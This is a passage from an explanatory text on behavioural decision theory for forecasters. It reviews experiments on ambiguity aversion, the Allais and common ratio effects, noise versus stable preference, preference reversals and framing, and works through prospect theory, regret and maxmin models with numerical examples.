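| Abdellaoui and colleagues | 115 | €50 | 74% valued the known and unknown urns differently |

The 80% and 74% include people who preferred the unknown urn and anyone whose two valuations differed slightly through carelessness. The 50% is stricter because it leaves out people who dislike ambiguity, but not enough to give up 20 cents.

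But we would also see 50% if everybody in that experiment had chosen at random. Baillon and colleagues address this with other groups, who answered two or six questions. If people had answered six questions at random, three quarters of them would have given inconsistent answers, and the actual answers were clearly more consistent than that. So around half of people in such experiments will probably pay a little to avoid unknown odds when they are about as likely to win as to lose. The participants came from only a few universities and mostly played for small sums, so the percentage may be quite different among executives.

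Mathematical training does not seem to remove the effect. In the French experiment, 80% of students at an elite engineering school valued the two urns differently, compared with 62.5% of the other students. Jabarian (2022) describes an experiment on how people can come to prefer known odds even when those odds are objectively worse for them.

### Odds that come in stages

One explanation is that people have trouble combining probabilities. You can think of the unknown urn as a two-stage lottery, in which the first stage decides how many balls are red and the second is the draw. If you consider every mixture equally likely, multiplying the probabilities and adding them up gives you a 50% chance of winning. Someone who does not combine the probabilities might dislike the unknown urn for the same reason she dislikes any complicated lottery.

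Halevy tested this by adding two urns with known odds in two stages. All his urns contained ten balls.

| | How the contents were decided |
|---|---|
| Urn 1 | 5 red and 5 black |
| Urn 2 | Unknown |
| Urn 3 | A ticket numbered from 0 to 10, drawn at random, gives the number of red balls |
| Urn 4 | A ticket, drawn at random, makes all ten balls red or all ten black |

People bet on a colour in urns 3 and 4 before anyone drew the tickets, so they had a 50% chance of winning with urns 1, 3 and 4. Anyone who combines the probabilities correctly should give all three the same price. Only 23 of the 142 people did so, and 22 of those 23 also gave the unknown urn the same price as urn 1. If pricing the three known urns equally were unrelated to pricing the unknown urn the same as urn 1, we would expect only four or five people to do both. Of the 119 who priced the three known urns differently,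 113 also gave the unknown urn a different price from urn 1.

Abdellaoui and colleagues found a weaker link when they repeated the comparison, so the evidence that ambiguity aversion is a failure to multiply probabilities is less strong than it first looks. Of their 17 students who combined the probabilities correctly, 4 still avoided ambiguity, and all 4 were engineers. Of the 30 who were neutral towards ambiguity, 17 failed to combine the probabilities correctly. Abdellaoui and colleagues also cite a later finding by Halevy that 20% to 30% of people still distinguish between known and unknown odds after being taught to combine probabilities.

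An experiment with students and policy makers, reported in *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), complicates the explanation further. Most participants combined the probabilities correctly when these were known and simple enough. Participants' attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely linked to their attitudes to two-stage uncertainty when they had to judge the second layer of probabilities for themselves.

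The explanation matters to a forecaster because it affects whether an analyst could change the decision. Suppose a drug company believes a trial has a 60% chance of success, and that a regulator would then have a 50% chance of approving the drug. If the directors undervalue the project because they don't combine the two figures, they may change their minds when an analyst tells them the overall chance is 30%. But if they are worried that nobody really knows either figure, the calculation may not reassure them.

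### Unlikely gains, and losses

All the experiments in the table above offered a gain at roughly even odds. In two other cases, the usual pattern reverses and people prefer ambiguity.

| | Unlikely | Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | People tend to seek ambiguity | People tend to avoid ambiguity |
| Loss | People tend to avoid ambiguity | People tend to seek ambiguity |

With moderate odds, people usually avoid ambiguity about gains and seek it about losses. When the odds of a gain are low, they may seek ambiguity instead. Suppose one urn holds ten balls of each of ten colours, another holds an unknown mixture of the same colours, and you win if you draw green. Someone who preferred the known urn when there were only two colours might now choose the unknown one, where much more than a tenth of the balls could be green.

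A common explanation is that people respond less to differences in probability when the odds are vague. They treat a small chance as larger when it is vague than when it is known, and a large chance as smaller. This makes an unlikely gain more attractive and a likely gain less attractive, and it does the opposite for losses. This lower sensitivity alone does not explain why people avoid ambiguity at even odds, so they probably also have some dislike of unknown odds.

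Abdellaoui and colleagues found a similar pattern when the odds were known but came in two stages. A separate group of 94 students valued simple and two-stage bets with the same chance of winning €50. On average, they valued the two-stage bet €0.36 less when that chance was 1/12, €1.20 less when it was 1/2 and €2.23 less when it was 11/12. This increase was clear only among students who saw the two-stage bets before the simple ones.

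A forecaster who has measured ambiguity aversion at even odds should therefore not assume that it applies to every decision. The same directors might avoid a new market in which they will probably succeed and still pay for a long-shot research project. They might insure against a rare accident whose odds nobody knows, but fight a lawsuit they will probably lose.

Trautmann and van de Kuilen's review of the experiments, *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), found mixed results on what strengthens or weakens ambiguity aversion, on the psychology behind it and on how it relates to behaviour outside the laboratory. A manager's answers about coloured balls are therefore weak evidence about what she will do in an unfamiliar market.

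### When people suspect a trick

Suppose an experimenter fills the unknown urn, announces that red wins, and asks whether you would rather draw from the known urn. You might say yes because you suspect that the unknown urn contains hardly any red balls. That suspicion is reasonable if the experimenter wants to save money, and your choice fits expected utility because you assign red a low probability.

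Asking about both colours helps only if people believe the urn's contents stay the same. Someone who suspects that red is rare should be happy to bet on black from the unknown urn, because black must then be common. But she can still choose the known urn both times if she thinks the experimenter might change the balls between questions.

The remedy is to let people pick the winning colour themselves once the urn is full. Abdellaoui and colleagues also kept the experimenter from knowing the contents by having a participant draw two covered balls from a bag of twelve in front of everyone. Those two balls became the unknown urn. In his $20 version, Halevy replaced the computer's simulated draws with real pouches of beads and let people check the contents of the known one. To fill the bag after people had chosen, Baillon and colleagues first had everyone seal their choice in an envelope.

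Letting people pick the colour can hide ambiguity aversion. Someone who avoids ambiguity could follow Raiffa's advice, toss a coin in her head to pick the colour, and then feel comfortable with the unknown urn. This does not seem to happen much. If people were tossing mental coins, filling the bag only after they had chosen should have made the coin useless and revealed more ambiguity aversion, but Baillon and colleagues found no sign of this.

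A second drawback is that the test can no longer identify people who like ambiguity, because someone who chooses the unknown bag may do so only because she believes it contains more of her colour. Of the 42 people who chose the unknown bag in the one-question experiment, 32 had picked blue, which suggests that many of them either expected more blue chips or liked blue.

### When the payment protects people from ambiguity

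Experimenters often ask several questions and then pay for one at random, which gives people a way to escape ambiguity. Suppose one question offers a prize for red, the other offers a prize for black, and a coin toss decides which one counts. If you choose the unknown bag both times, you win on a red chip when the red question counts and on a black chip when the black question counts. You therefore have a 50% chance of winning, whatever the bag contains, so someone who hates unknown odds can take the unknown bag twice and collect the extra 20 cents.

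This works only if people think about the two questions together. Baillon and colleagues tested this by comparing the group that answered one question with four groups that answered several and were paid for one at random. Half of the one-question group gave up 20 cents to know the odds. In the other groups, only 25% to 29% made this choice on both colours. If the groups were otherwise alike, about half of the people who avoid ambiguity seemed indifferent to it when they answered several questions.

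The researchers expected to prevent this by having each person draw a sealed envelope, before making any choices, that contained the question that would count, but this made no clear difference. When they repeated the study with 215 people during the pandemic, random payment lowered the share by about 11 percentage points, a smaller effect that chance could explain (p = 0.093). Restrictions forced them to stop before reaching their planned number of participants, and they suspect that people who dislike uncertainty were less willing to come to a laboratory at that time. The size of the problem is therefore uncertain, but experiments that pay for a random question may well underestimate ambiguity aversion.

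The safest remedy is to ask each person only one question, let her choose the colour, offer slightly more for the unknown urn and pay her for that answer. You then learn how many people avoid ambiguity, but not how strongly each person avoids it or who seeks it. To learn those things, you need to ask more questions and assume that people treat each one separately.

A forecaster can test a particular manager on the decision itself by asking what known chance of winning she would accept in place of a bet that the regulator approves the merger and, at a different time, in place of a bet that it refuses. Both questions should offer the same imaginary prize. Because no money changes hands, random payment cannot protect her from ambiguity, although her answers may not show exactly what she would do with real stakes. She might also suspect that whoever offers the bet has inside information, so each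 question should say that the other side knows no more than she does. She avoids ambiguity about this merger if her two answers add up to clearly less than 100%, and seeks it if they add up to clearly more.

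## Telling a stable preference from noise, error or confusion

A manager who gives the Allais answers may really value the options that way, or she may have made a mistake or been nearly indifferent. A stable preference should show up again in other decisions with similar odds, so the forecast should include it. An error may disappear with practice, when an adviser points it out, or when the board papers set out the odds more clearly. If her answers simply vary from day to day, expected utility may still predict most of her choices.

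Economists have argued about this mainly over the common ratio effect, because random variation can produce something that looks just like it.

### How noise imitates the common ratio effect

People often answer the same question differently when an experimenter repeats it. The usual way to model this choice noise is to make an option more likely to be picked the larger its advantage in expected utility. One common version is the logistic rule,

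P(safer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the expected utility of the safer option minus that of the riskier one, in units that depend on how noisy the person is. If d = 0, she is indifferent and picks each option half the time.

If d = 1 for the choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, she picks the sure thing 73% of the time. If both winning probabilities are then cut to a quarter of their original values and u(0) = 0, the expected utility of each option also falls to a quarter. That makes d = 0.25, and she picks the safer option only 56% of the time. The share drops by 17 points even though her utility function hasn't changed.

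If the noise in her two answers is independent, she gives the Allais pattern 32% of the time and the reverse pattern 15% of the time. An experimenter who only checks which pattern is more common would count her answers as evidence against expected utility. The economist Graham Loomes warned about this in 2005.

The same noise does not explain the common consequence effect. Replacing a shared 89% chance of 1 million with nothing lowers the utility of both options by the same amount, so d does not change and the rule predicts the same share in both questions. To produce a gap like the one in Nairobi, the noise would have to be larger in one question than in the other.

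In another model of noise, by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, a person's utility function varies from moment to moment, but she always maximises expected utility. Shrinking both probabilities by the same factor never changes which option is better under a given utility function, so she should pick the safer option equally often in both questions. In this model, any real gap between the two rates counts against expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, prefer this account. They point out that the usual rule adds a separate error to each lottery, so the preferences it produces at any one moment almost never satisfy independence. It can even make someone choose a smaller chance of the same prize. But psychologists have repeatedly found that people make more errors when two options are close in value,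 as the usual rule predicts, so a forecaster can't rule it out.

### Asking for amounts instead of choices

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking people to state amounts of money. Suppose we ask the manager what sure sum is as good as a 60% chance of 10 million, and then what sum, won with a 25% chance, is as good as a 15% chance of 10 million. Under expected utility, she should give the same answer both times, say 4 million. If she has a real common ratio preference, her second answer should be higher, because the riskier option gains appeal when the alternative is no longer certain. Noise affects both answers, but if it pushes them up as often as down, it should not make one systematically higher.

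McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic difference of this kind among 900 people in an online experiment. Individuals varied a lot, and those whose amounts showed the effect were also more likely to show it when choosing. The same people answered ordinary pairs of choices, and the researchers used these answers to show that noise can create a common ratio effect in someone who has no such preference.

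Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that symmetric errors in utility may become lopsided when people give their answers in money. Suppose someone with u(x) = √x is asked what certain amount she values as much as an 80% chance of $100. The gamble's expected utility is 8, so the correct answer is $64. If an error adds or subtracts 2 units of utility, she answers $100 or $36, which averages $68. If both probabilities are halved, she is asked what prize, at a 50% chance, she values as much as a 40% chance of $100. The correct answer is still $64, but the same error matters twice as much because the utilities at stake are half as large. She answers $144 or $16, which averages $80. Her average answer has risen by $12 even though she has no common ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, if the person is risk-averse enough, noise can make the two averages equal any pair of positive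 amounts. Counting how many people give a higher second answer avoids this bias, but the result depends on how the errors in the two answers are related.

The proof shows that the test can give a wrong result, but not that it did. In my example, noise creates a common ratio effect, whereas McGranaghan and colleagues found none. Errors could hide a real effect only if they were smaller in the second question, after allowing for the lower odds.

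People's stated amounts are biased in some settings. In *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2026) asked 252 people to value the same lotteries in four formats. One pair was a 20% chance of $3 and a 2% chance of $30. When people stated what prize, won with a 20% chance, would be as good as each lottery, most valued the $30 lottery more highly. When they stated what chance of winning $30 would be as good, most valued the $3 lottery more highly. The four formats produced four different sets of majority rankings. Shubatt and Yang's explanation is that people who are unsure drift towards the range of answers that are hard to compare with the lottery, and that the format determines where that range lies.

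Even so, their model supports the design that McGranaghan and colleagues used. The two questions in that design involve equally difficult comparisons, so the bias is the same in both and cancels when you compare the answers. The 2024 result is therefore good evidence that people have no general common ratio preference when they state amounts, but weaker evidence about managers who choose between two projects without putting a price on either.

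### Whether the majority changes sides

Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose a stricter test, which counts a common ratio effect only if most choices favour the safer option in the first question and the riskier option in the second. Under the logistic rule, noise can pull a person's 73% rate of choosing the safer option down towards 50% but never below it. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 result passes the test, since 80% of people chose the safer option in the first question and only 35% did in the second, where the odds of winning were lower.

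| | Majority flips in the Allais direction | Majority flips in the opposite direction | No flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 published designs | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| Choices in the 2024 experiment | 10% | 10% | 80% |

In the published designs, flips in the Allais direction are clearly more common than flips in the opposite direction, and designs with a flip in either direction account for about half of all participants. The 2024 choices don't show this difference between the two directions.

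Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that it is too lenient to accept expected utility whenever some kind of noise could have produced the results. They simulated experiments in which people followed prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's rival to expected utility, which includes probability weighting. The lenient standard rejected expected utility in only 3 of 10,000 simulations, while the majority test rejected it in 9,727.

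But the majority test is more reliable for one person than for a group. Suppose 70% of a group have d = 1 and the other 30% strongly prefer the riskier option, with d = −4. Under the logistic rule, 52% of choices favour the safer option. After the odds shrink to a quarter, only 47% do. The majority has flipped, although everyone in the group has a stable utility function and ordinary noise. A flip as large as Kahneman and Tversky's would require much more extreme assumptions. Narrow flips in the published designs are therefore weak evidence, while wide ones are hard to explain by noise.

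The amounts and odds that researchers choose help explain why the two rows of the table differ so much. As with the small sums in Nairobi, few people will switch if almost everyone clearly prefers the same option, so a common ratio preference shows up only when the first choice is fairly close. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated one person who followed prospect theory and checked her choices for 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds. Her preference flipped in only 383 of them, or 10.5%, and each time the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. Earlier researchers mostly chose sure amounts in this region, between 75% and 100% of the average payoff, while McGranaghan and colleagues covered a wider range.

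The simulation does not explain why the majority flipped in the opposite direction in 10% of the 2024 comparisons, since the simulated person never did. It does show that the effect's 41% rate applies to choices where researchers expected the effect, while the effect's 10% rate applies to a broader set of choices. If a manager must choose between a safe project and a risky one with a much higher average return, a common ratio preference will rarely change the forecast.

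### Repeating the same question

We can separate noise from preference more directly by asking the same person the same question many times. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues did this with 115 students in Zurich. Each student answered 18 questions 11 times, with other questions in between, and received the outcome of one randomly selected choice. Every student was inconsistent at least once, and on the 12 questions that tested for the two Allais effects, students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases.

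The researchers also timed the answers. People tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option, so a quick choice is better evidence of preference than a slow one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a student prefers x to y only if, at every time limit t,

(share of repetitions in which she chose x within t) ≥ (share in which she chose y within t),

with a strict inequality for at least one t. Choosing x six times out of eleven is not enough if her quickest choices were for y. When the condition holds, every model in a very broad class that fits both her choices and her response times must give x the higher utility, whatever form the noise takes. When it fails, they draw no conclusion. It held in 89% of cases.

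The table includes only students whose preferences were clear in both questions of a pair, and gives the percentage who preferred the riskier option.

| | When the safer option is certain | When neither option is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, pair 1 | 9% | 61% |
| Common ratio, pair 2 | 12% | 65% |
| Common ratio, pair 3 | 14% | 52% |
| Common consequence, pair 1 | 37% | 52% |
| Common consequence, pair 2 | 33% | 31% |
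| Common consequence, pair 3 | 34% | 53% |

This is the best evidence that at least some people have a real common ratio preference. It contradicts the 2024 experiment less than it may seem to, because the Zurich questions included a close call, where the effect is most likely to appear. Participants chose between 16 francs for sure and an 80% chance of 21 francs, which is worth 16.80 on average. They were again students playing for small prizes, but the method is useful for anyone who can ask a manager the same question several times.

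### What people do when they see the axiom

A person can answer consistently all afternoon and still hold a preference they would call a mistake on reflection. Savage, for example, changed his own Allais answers after thinking about them. In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether others would do the same. They showed 29 people an argument against the answers they had given and let them choose again. The most common pattern of answers still violated the sure-thing principle. But the study was small and used imaginary money.

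Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people who could win real money. Those who had broken the principle read Savage's argument for following it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it.

| | First answers | After reading the opposing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle | 87 | 86 |
| Broke it | 60 | 61 |

The totals hardly moved, even though many people switched. Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 32 switched to following the principle. Of the 87 who read Allais's, 33 switched to breaking it, 31 of them to the Allais pattern. At first, the Allais pattern and its reverse were about equally common. Afterwards, 50 people gave the Allais pattern and 11 gave the reverse. Only 17 people gave the Allais pattern both times.

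The experiment therefore gives some support to Allais's view that reasonable people may reject the axiom, but it also shows that many people had no firm view. Nobody answered again without first reading an argument, so some of the switching may have been ordinary noise. Some people may also have switched to please the experimenter, although this can't fully explain why one argument changed more minds than the other.

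Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% selected the sure-thing principle. Three quarters of these people then broke it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% changed their choices, 16% gave up the rule, and about half did neither. The researchers concluded that most violations are errors. That conclusion is too strong as a guide to behaviour, because only a third corrected their choices. People may also endorse an abstract rule that they would reject once they saw what it meant for a particular gamble.

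The manager's choice may depend on whether anyone makes the argument to her before she decides. If an analyst on her staff routinely checks decisions for consistency, the manager may drop an Allais pattern that she showed when answering alone. If nobody does, the forecaster should expect her to behave as she did in the test.

### Mistakes about complicated options

Economists have also argued that people misjudge lotteries because lotteries are hard to value. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes of money. In one lottery, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the risky version, a participant received the contents of one randomly chosen box. In the riskless version, which he called a mirror, the participant received the average amount per box, which was $22.50, for certain.

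Anyone who values that mirror at less than $22.50 is making a mistake, because attitudes to risk are irrelevant to its value. Yet people tended to undervalue mirrors in which most boxes held $25 and overvalue those in which few did. Researchers usually attribute the same pattern in lotteries to probability weighting, which is also one of the main explanations of the common ratio effect. People who made larger errors with mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average payoff. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake caused by complexity.

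Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu objected in 2025 that many participants had not understood the mirrors. Three quarters made at least one error in the comprehension questions, perhaps because they thought a mirror paid out like a lottery. Among the quarter who made no errors, median valuations of mirrors were at or close to the correct amount, while valuations of lotteries still showed the usual pattern.

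In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answered that the training questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as participants received corrections. He also showed that average errors still followed the usual pattern among people who had made no mistakes in training. About three quarters of wrong valuations were off in the expected direction, and the link between mirrors and lotteries remained.

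The average and the median disagree partly because careless answers can make people appear to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones. A 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50 on average, so someone who answers at random between nothing and $25 will usually overvalue it, and will usually undervalue a 90% chance. A minority of careless people can therefore shift the average in these directions while the median stays correct. In a revision announced as *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, the critics argue that noisy answers also explain why errors in mirrors and lotteries are correlated.

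Another objection accepts Oprea's finding but disputes his inference. Even if people weight probabilities because lotteries are complicated, they still do so when they face lotteries, so prospect theory may describe their choices correctly. A post on the research blog Data Colada described Oprea as claiming that prospect theory explains the patterns wrongly. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea said it was not quite right that he rejected the theory, which has always been descriptive. For a forecaster, this narrows the dispute to whether the patterns would shrink if the options were easier to evaluate.

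*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the common ratio effect reflects a preference or confusion. Before each choice, 666 people filled in a table with the probability and payment attached to each colour of ticket. They got 11% of the tables for risky choices wrong. When they filled in the tables correctly, they chose the safer option 15 percentage points more often if it was certain than if the chances of winning in both options were cut to a fifth. The gap was only 8 points when they made mistakes in the tables. Misreading the odds therefore does not cause the effect.

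The researchers also used riskless versions, in which every ticket paid the same amount but people had to calculate it. When they limited the analysis to people who understood that there was no risk, or made the lack of risk more obvious, the common ratio effect became much weaker in the riskless choices but remained strong in the risky ones. This favours Oprea's critics, but it does not show that the risky choices were free of mistakes, because many people who filled in a riskless table correctly still chose the smaller payment.

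The experiment also doesn't rule out noise. Overall, people took the safer option 74% of the time when it was certain and about 59% of the time after the odds shrank. A logistic chooser who started at 74% would fall to about 55%, so noise alone could produce a gap of this size. The experiment is better evidence against confusion about the odds than against random variation.

Bernheim and colleagues found that asking people how confident they are in their choices is an unreliable way to identify mistakes. People often said they lacked confidence because the gamble might turn out badly or because they were nearly indifferent, not because they thought they had chosen wrongly.

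### Cycles, prices and wording

Before attributing a manager's choices to a failure of the independence axiom, a forecaster should check whether the manager has consistent preferences at all. If the preferences are circular, as Savage once noticed his own were, replacing expected utility with another theory that assigns each option a single value won't help.

Amos Tversky published the classic evidence for such cycles in 1969. His gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the chance rising and the prize falling in small steps. Some people ignored the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and chose the larger prize, but chose the better odds when comparing the two ends of the range, where the difference was too big to ignore. Tversky selected eight people who seemed likely to do this, so his experiment shows that cycles can occur but not how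 common they are.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued in 2011 that a person can appear to have circular preferences when she is switching between consistent rankings. If she ranks the options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest, she will choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Any consistent ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences, so the shares of the time she chooses each way cannot add up to more than 2. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied such conditions to repeated choices, almost everyone's answers were compatible with shifting but transitive preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that the method based on response times has since found violations of transitivity in risky choices, so the question is still open. You can test one manager by asking her to choose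 from each of the three pairs about ten times and checking whether the shares add up to clearly more than 2.

In a related problem, called preference reversal, people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the large one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this in 1971. David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would disappear with proper payment, but in 1979 they found that it did not. Shubatt and Yang's participants contradicted themselves even without making a direct choice. Whenever two formats led to opposite majority rankings, at least half of the people ranked the lotteries inconsistently. A forecaster who asks the manager what each project is worth may therefore be wrong to predict that she will choose the one she values more, even if her choices obey every axiom.

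Wording can also change the answer. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for sure and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% of respondents chose the sure programme. When the same sure programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. The theory represents both versions as the same pair of lotteries, so it can't explain the change. To check for this effect, you can describe a project to the manager once in terms of profit and once in terms of the shortfall from a target, keeping the final amounts the same.

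### From the checks to a forecast

| What the manager does | What a forecaster can assume |
|---|---|
| Her answers vary more as the odds shrink, but she usually chooses the same kind of option | Expected utility with noise is adequate. Forecast a probability of each choice, closer to 50% for long odds. |
| Over many repetitions, her usual choice changes in the Allais direction | She has a preference that expected utility cannot describe, and it should carry over to similar close calls. |
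| Her answer changes when you display the odds more clearly | The pattern depends on the display. Use the answer she gave with the format of her board papers. |
| She changes her answer after hearing an argument | The forecast depends on the advice she will receive before deciding. |
| Her prices and her choices disagree | Use choices to predict choices, and prices to predict what she would pay. |
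| Her choices go in circles more than shifting rankings allow | No single ranking predicts her. Ask about the exact pair of options that she will face. |

Forecasters often can't run these checks on the person whose decision they need to predict. The best guide is then how close the options are in average payoff. When one option is clearly better on average, expected utility theory and its rivals will usually predict the same choice. When a guaranteed payoff is close to the average payoff of a gamble, forecasters should expect a manager to be more cautious than her choices between long shots suggest, and should be less confident in the forecast.

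## Choosing a model of the individual and checking its predictions

A forecaster who knows that a manager is likely to be cautious when one option is certain still has to estimate how cautious. This requires a model that uses a few of the manager's answers to estimate the probability that she will choose each option. The candidate models differ in how they treat probabilities, losses and unknown odds. Each extra feature adds a parameter that the forecaster has to estimate from the same few answers.

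### Expected utility with noise

The simplest candidate combines expected utility with the logistic rule for choice noise. A common version gives an amount x the utility u(x) = x^a and sets d in that rule to k(U(P) − U(Q)) for a choice between P and Q. The forecaster estimates a, which measures how cautious the person is, and k, which measures how consistent she is. If a = 1, only the average payoff matters to her. With only two numbers to estimate, the forecaster has few ways to mistake an accident in the person's answers for a preference. A known weakness of the model is that it cannot predict a switch in a person's usual choice between the two questions of an Allais pair. The same noise rule can, and usually should, be added to every other model in this section.

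### Probability weighting, losses and the reference point

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, keeps the utility function but replaces probabilities with decision weights. Order the outcomes from the best, x₁, to the worst, xₙ. The value of the lottery is

V = π₁u(x₁) + π₂u(x₂) + … + πₙu(xₙ),

where πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

The function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. An outcome's weight is w applied to the chance of doing at least that well, minus w applied to the chance of doing better. If w(p) = p, the weights are the probabilities and the model is expected utility. A model that weighted each probability separately would be simpler but could predict that someone will choose an option that is worse in every respect.

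Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, adds a reference point. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from that point, and losses count for more. Their functions were

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these numbers, someone who could lose $100 on the toss of a coin would want a prize of about $274 before she accepted the bet.

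Prospect theory has the advantage of covering the Allais patterns, the reluctance to risk losses and the effect of wording in one formula. A forecaster using it can most easily go wrong in choosing the reference point. A profit of 8 million is a gain compared with last year's 5 million and a loss compared with a target of 10 million, and the forecaster can't tell from the theory which comparison the manager makes. The forecaster has to fix the reference point before seeing the manager's choice, for example by checking which figure her bonus depends on, because a reference point picked afterwards can make the model fit almost any choice.

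### The common ratio pair worked through

The calculations below apply the 1992 numbers to two choices. The first is between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. The second divides both chances by four, so it is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The values come from unrounded weights.

| | Weight on winning | Value of the prize | Value of the option | Equally good sure amount |
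|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | 1 | 1,148 | 1,148 | $3,000 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.61 | 1,478 | 898 | $2,270 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.29 | 1,148 | 334 | $737 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.26 | 1,478 | 386 | $868 |

The model predicts the sure $3,000 in the first question and the chance of $4,000 in the second, as most people chose in 1979.

The reversal comes from the weights. The value of $3,000 is 0.78 of the value of $4,000, so the model predicts the riskier choice only when that option's weight is more than 0.78 of the safer option's weight. In the first question, the ratio of the weights is 0.61, so the model predicts the safer choice. In the second, it is 0.26/0.29, or about 0.90, so the model predicts the riskier one. Under expected utility, this ratio is 0.80 in both questions, so no utility function predicts both choices.

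### Where the models agree

A forecaster can use the same arithmetic to find when the choice of model doesn't matter. This involves keeping the $4,000 prize fixed and varying the smaller one, using a power of 0.88 in both models.

| Smaller prize | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Below $2,270 | Riskier both times | Riskier both times |
| $2,270 to $3,104 | Riskier both times | Safer, then riskier |
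| $3,104 to $3,535 | Safer both times | Safer, then riskier |
| Above $3,535 | Safer both times | Safer both times |

The two models make different predictions only in the range from $2,270 to $3,535, and there they disagree about only one of the two questions. A forecaster predicting a choice between $1,500 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000 can use expected utility and does not need to estimate a weighting function.

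People often choose the sure million in Allais's first question and the riskier option in his second. This pattern motivated prospect theory, but the theory's 1992 parameters don't predict it. In the first question, the 1992 weights turn the 1% chance of nothing into a weight of almost 9%, which favours the sure million. But with a power of 0.88, 5 million is attractive enough to make the riskier option worth about 1.58 million for sure, so the model predicts the riskier option in both questions. To predict the pattern with the same weights, the power would have to be between about 0.03 and 0.24, which would make the utility function bend far more sharply. The 1992 parameters do predict the corresponding reversal in Kahneman and Tversky's version, where the prizes are 2,400 and 2,500. This fits the finding that the pattern is more common when the prizes are close together. Whether prospect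 theory predicts the Allais choices therefore depends on the prizes and the parameters.

The models also give different predictions for the manager who considered 4 million as good as a 60% chance of 10 million. Expected utility gave Project B, a 90% chance of 4 million, the higher value. With the 1992 weights, her answer implies that 4 million has w(0.6) = 0.47 of the utility of 10 million. Project B is then worth 0.71 × 0.47 = 0.34, and Project A, a 50% chance of 10 million, is worth 0.42. Prospect theory therefore predicts that she will choose Project A, because the drop from certainty to 90% reduces Project B's value by almost three tenths. Her one answer can't show which prediction is right, so the forecaster needs evidence about how people respond to drops of this size.

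### Regret

Regret theory explains the common ratio effect without weighting probabilities. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, illustrate it with a formula by the decision theorist David Bell, in which an outcome y is worth

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)),

where z is what the other option would have paid. If λ = 0.003, ending up $1,000 behind the other option costs about 19 units, ending up $3,000 behind costs about 8,100, and ending up $4,000 behind costs about 163,000. In the first question, taking the sure $3,000 risks missing only an extra $1,000, while gambling brings a 20% chance of missing $3,000. In the second, choosing the $3,000 prize brings a 15% chance of winning nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000, and avoiding this matters most. The formula therefore gives the sure thing and then the chance of $4,000.

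The 15% is correct only if separate draws decide the two options. Suppose instead that one ticket out of 100 decides both, with tickets 1 to 20 winning the $4,000 and tickets 1 to 25 winning the $3,000. Anyone who chose the $3,000 prize and won nothing would then have won nothing either way. The same formula now predicts that people will choose the $3,000 prize in the second question, and the reversal disappears. A forecaster who uses regret theory therefore has to know whether the manager's two projects depend on the same events, such as one regulator's decision, and whether the manager will find out how the rejected project would have done. Koch and colleagues also show that preferences of this kind can be circular when read as preferences between the outcomes people actually receive.

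### Two models for unknown odds

All these models need probabilities. When some are missing, the most widely used alternatives are maxmin expected utility and the smooth ambiguity model.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The chooser has a set C of probability estimates that she considers possible, and she values an act f by the least favourable of them:

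V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s)u(f(s)),

where s runs over the ways the world might turn out. This fits the director who treated a bet on the regulator's approval like a 40% chance and a bet on refusal like a 45% chance. Her set contains every probability of approval from 40% to 55%. She uses 40% when approval is good for her and 55% when it is bad. If a contract pays her 100 on approval and 60 on refusal, and utility is proportional to money, she values it at 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 60 = 76. If the payments are swapped, she values it at 0.55 × 60 + 0.45 × 100 = 78.

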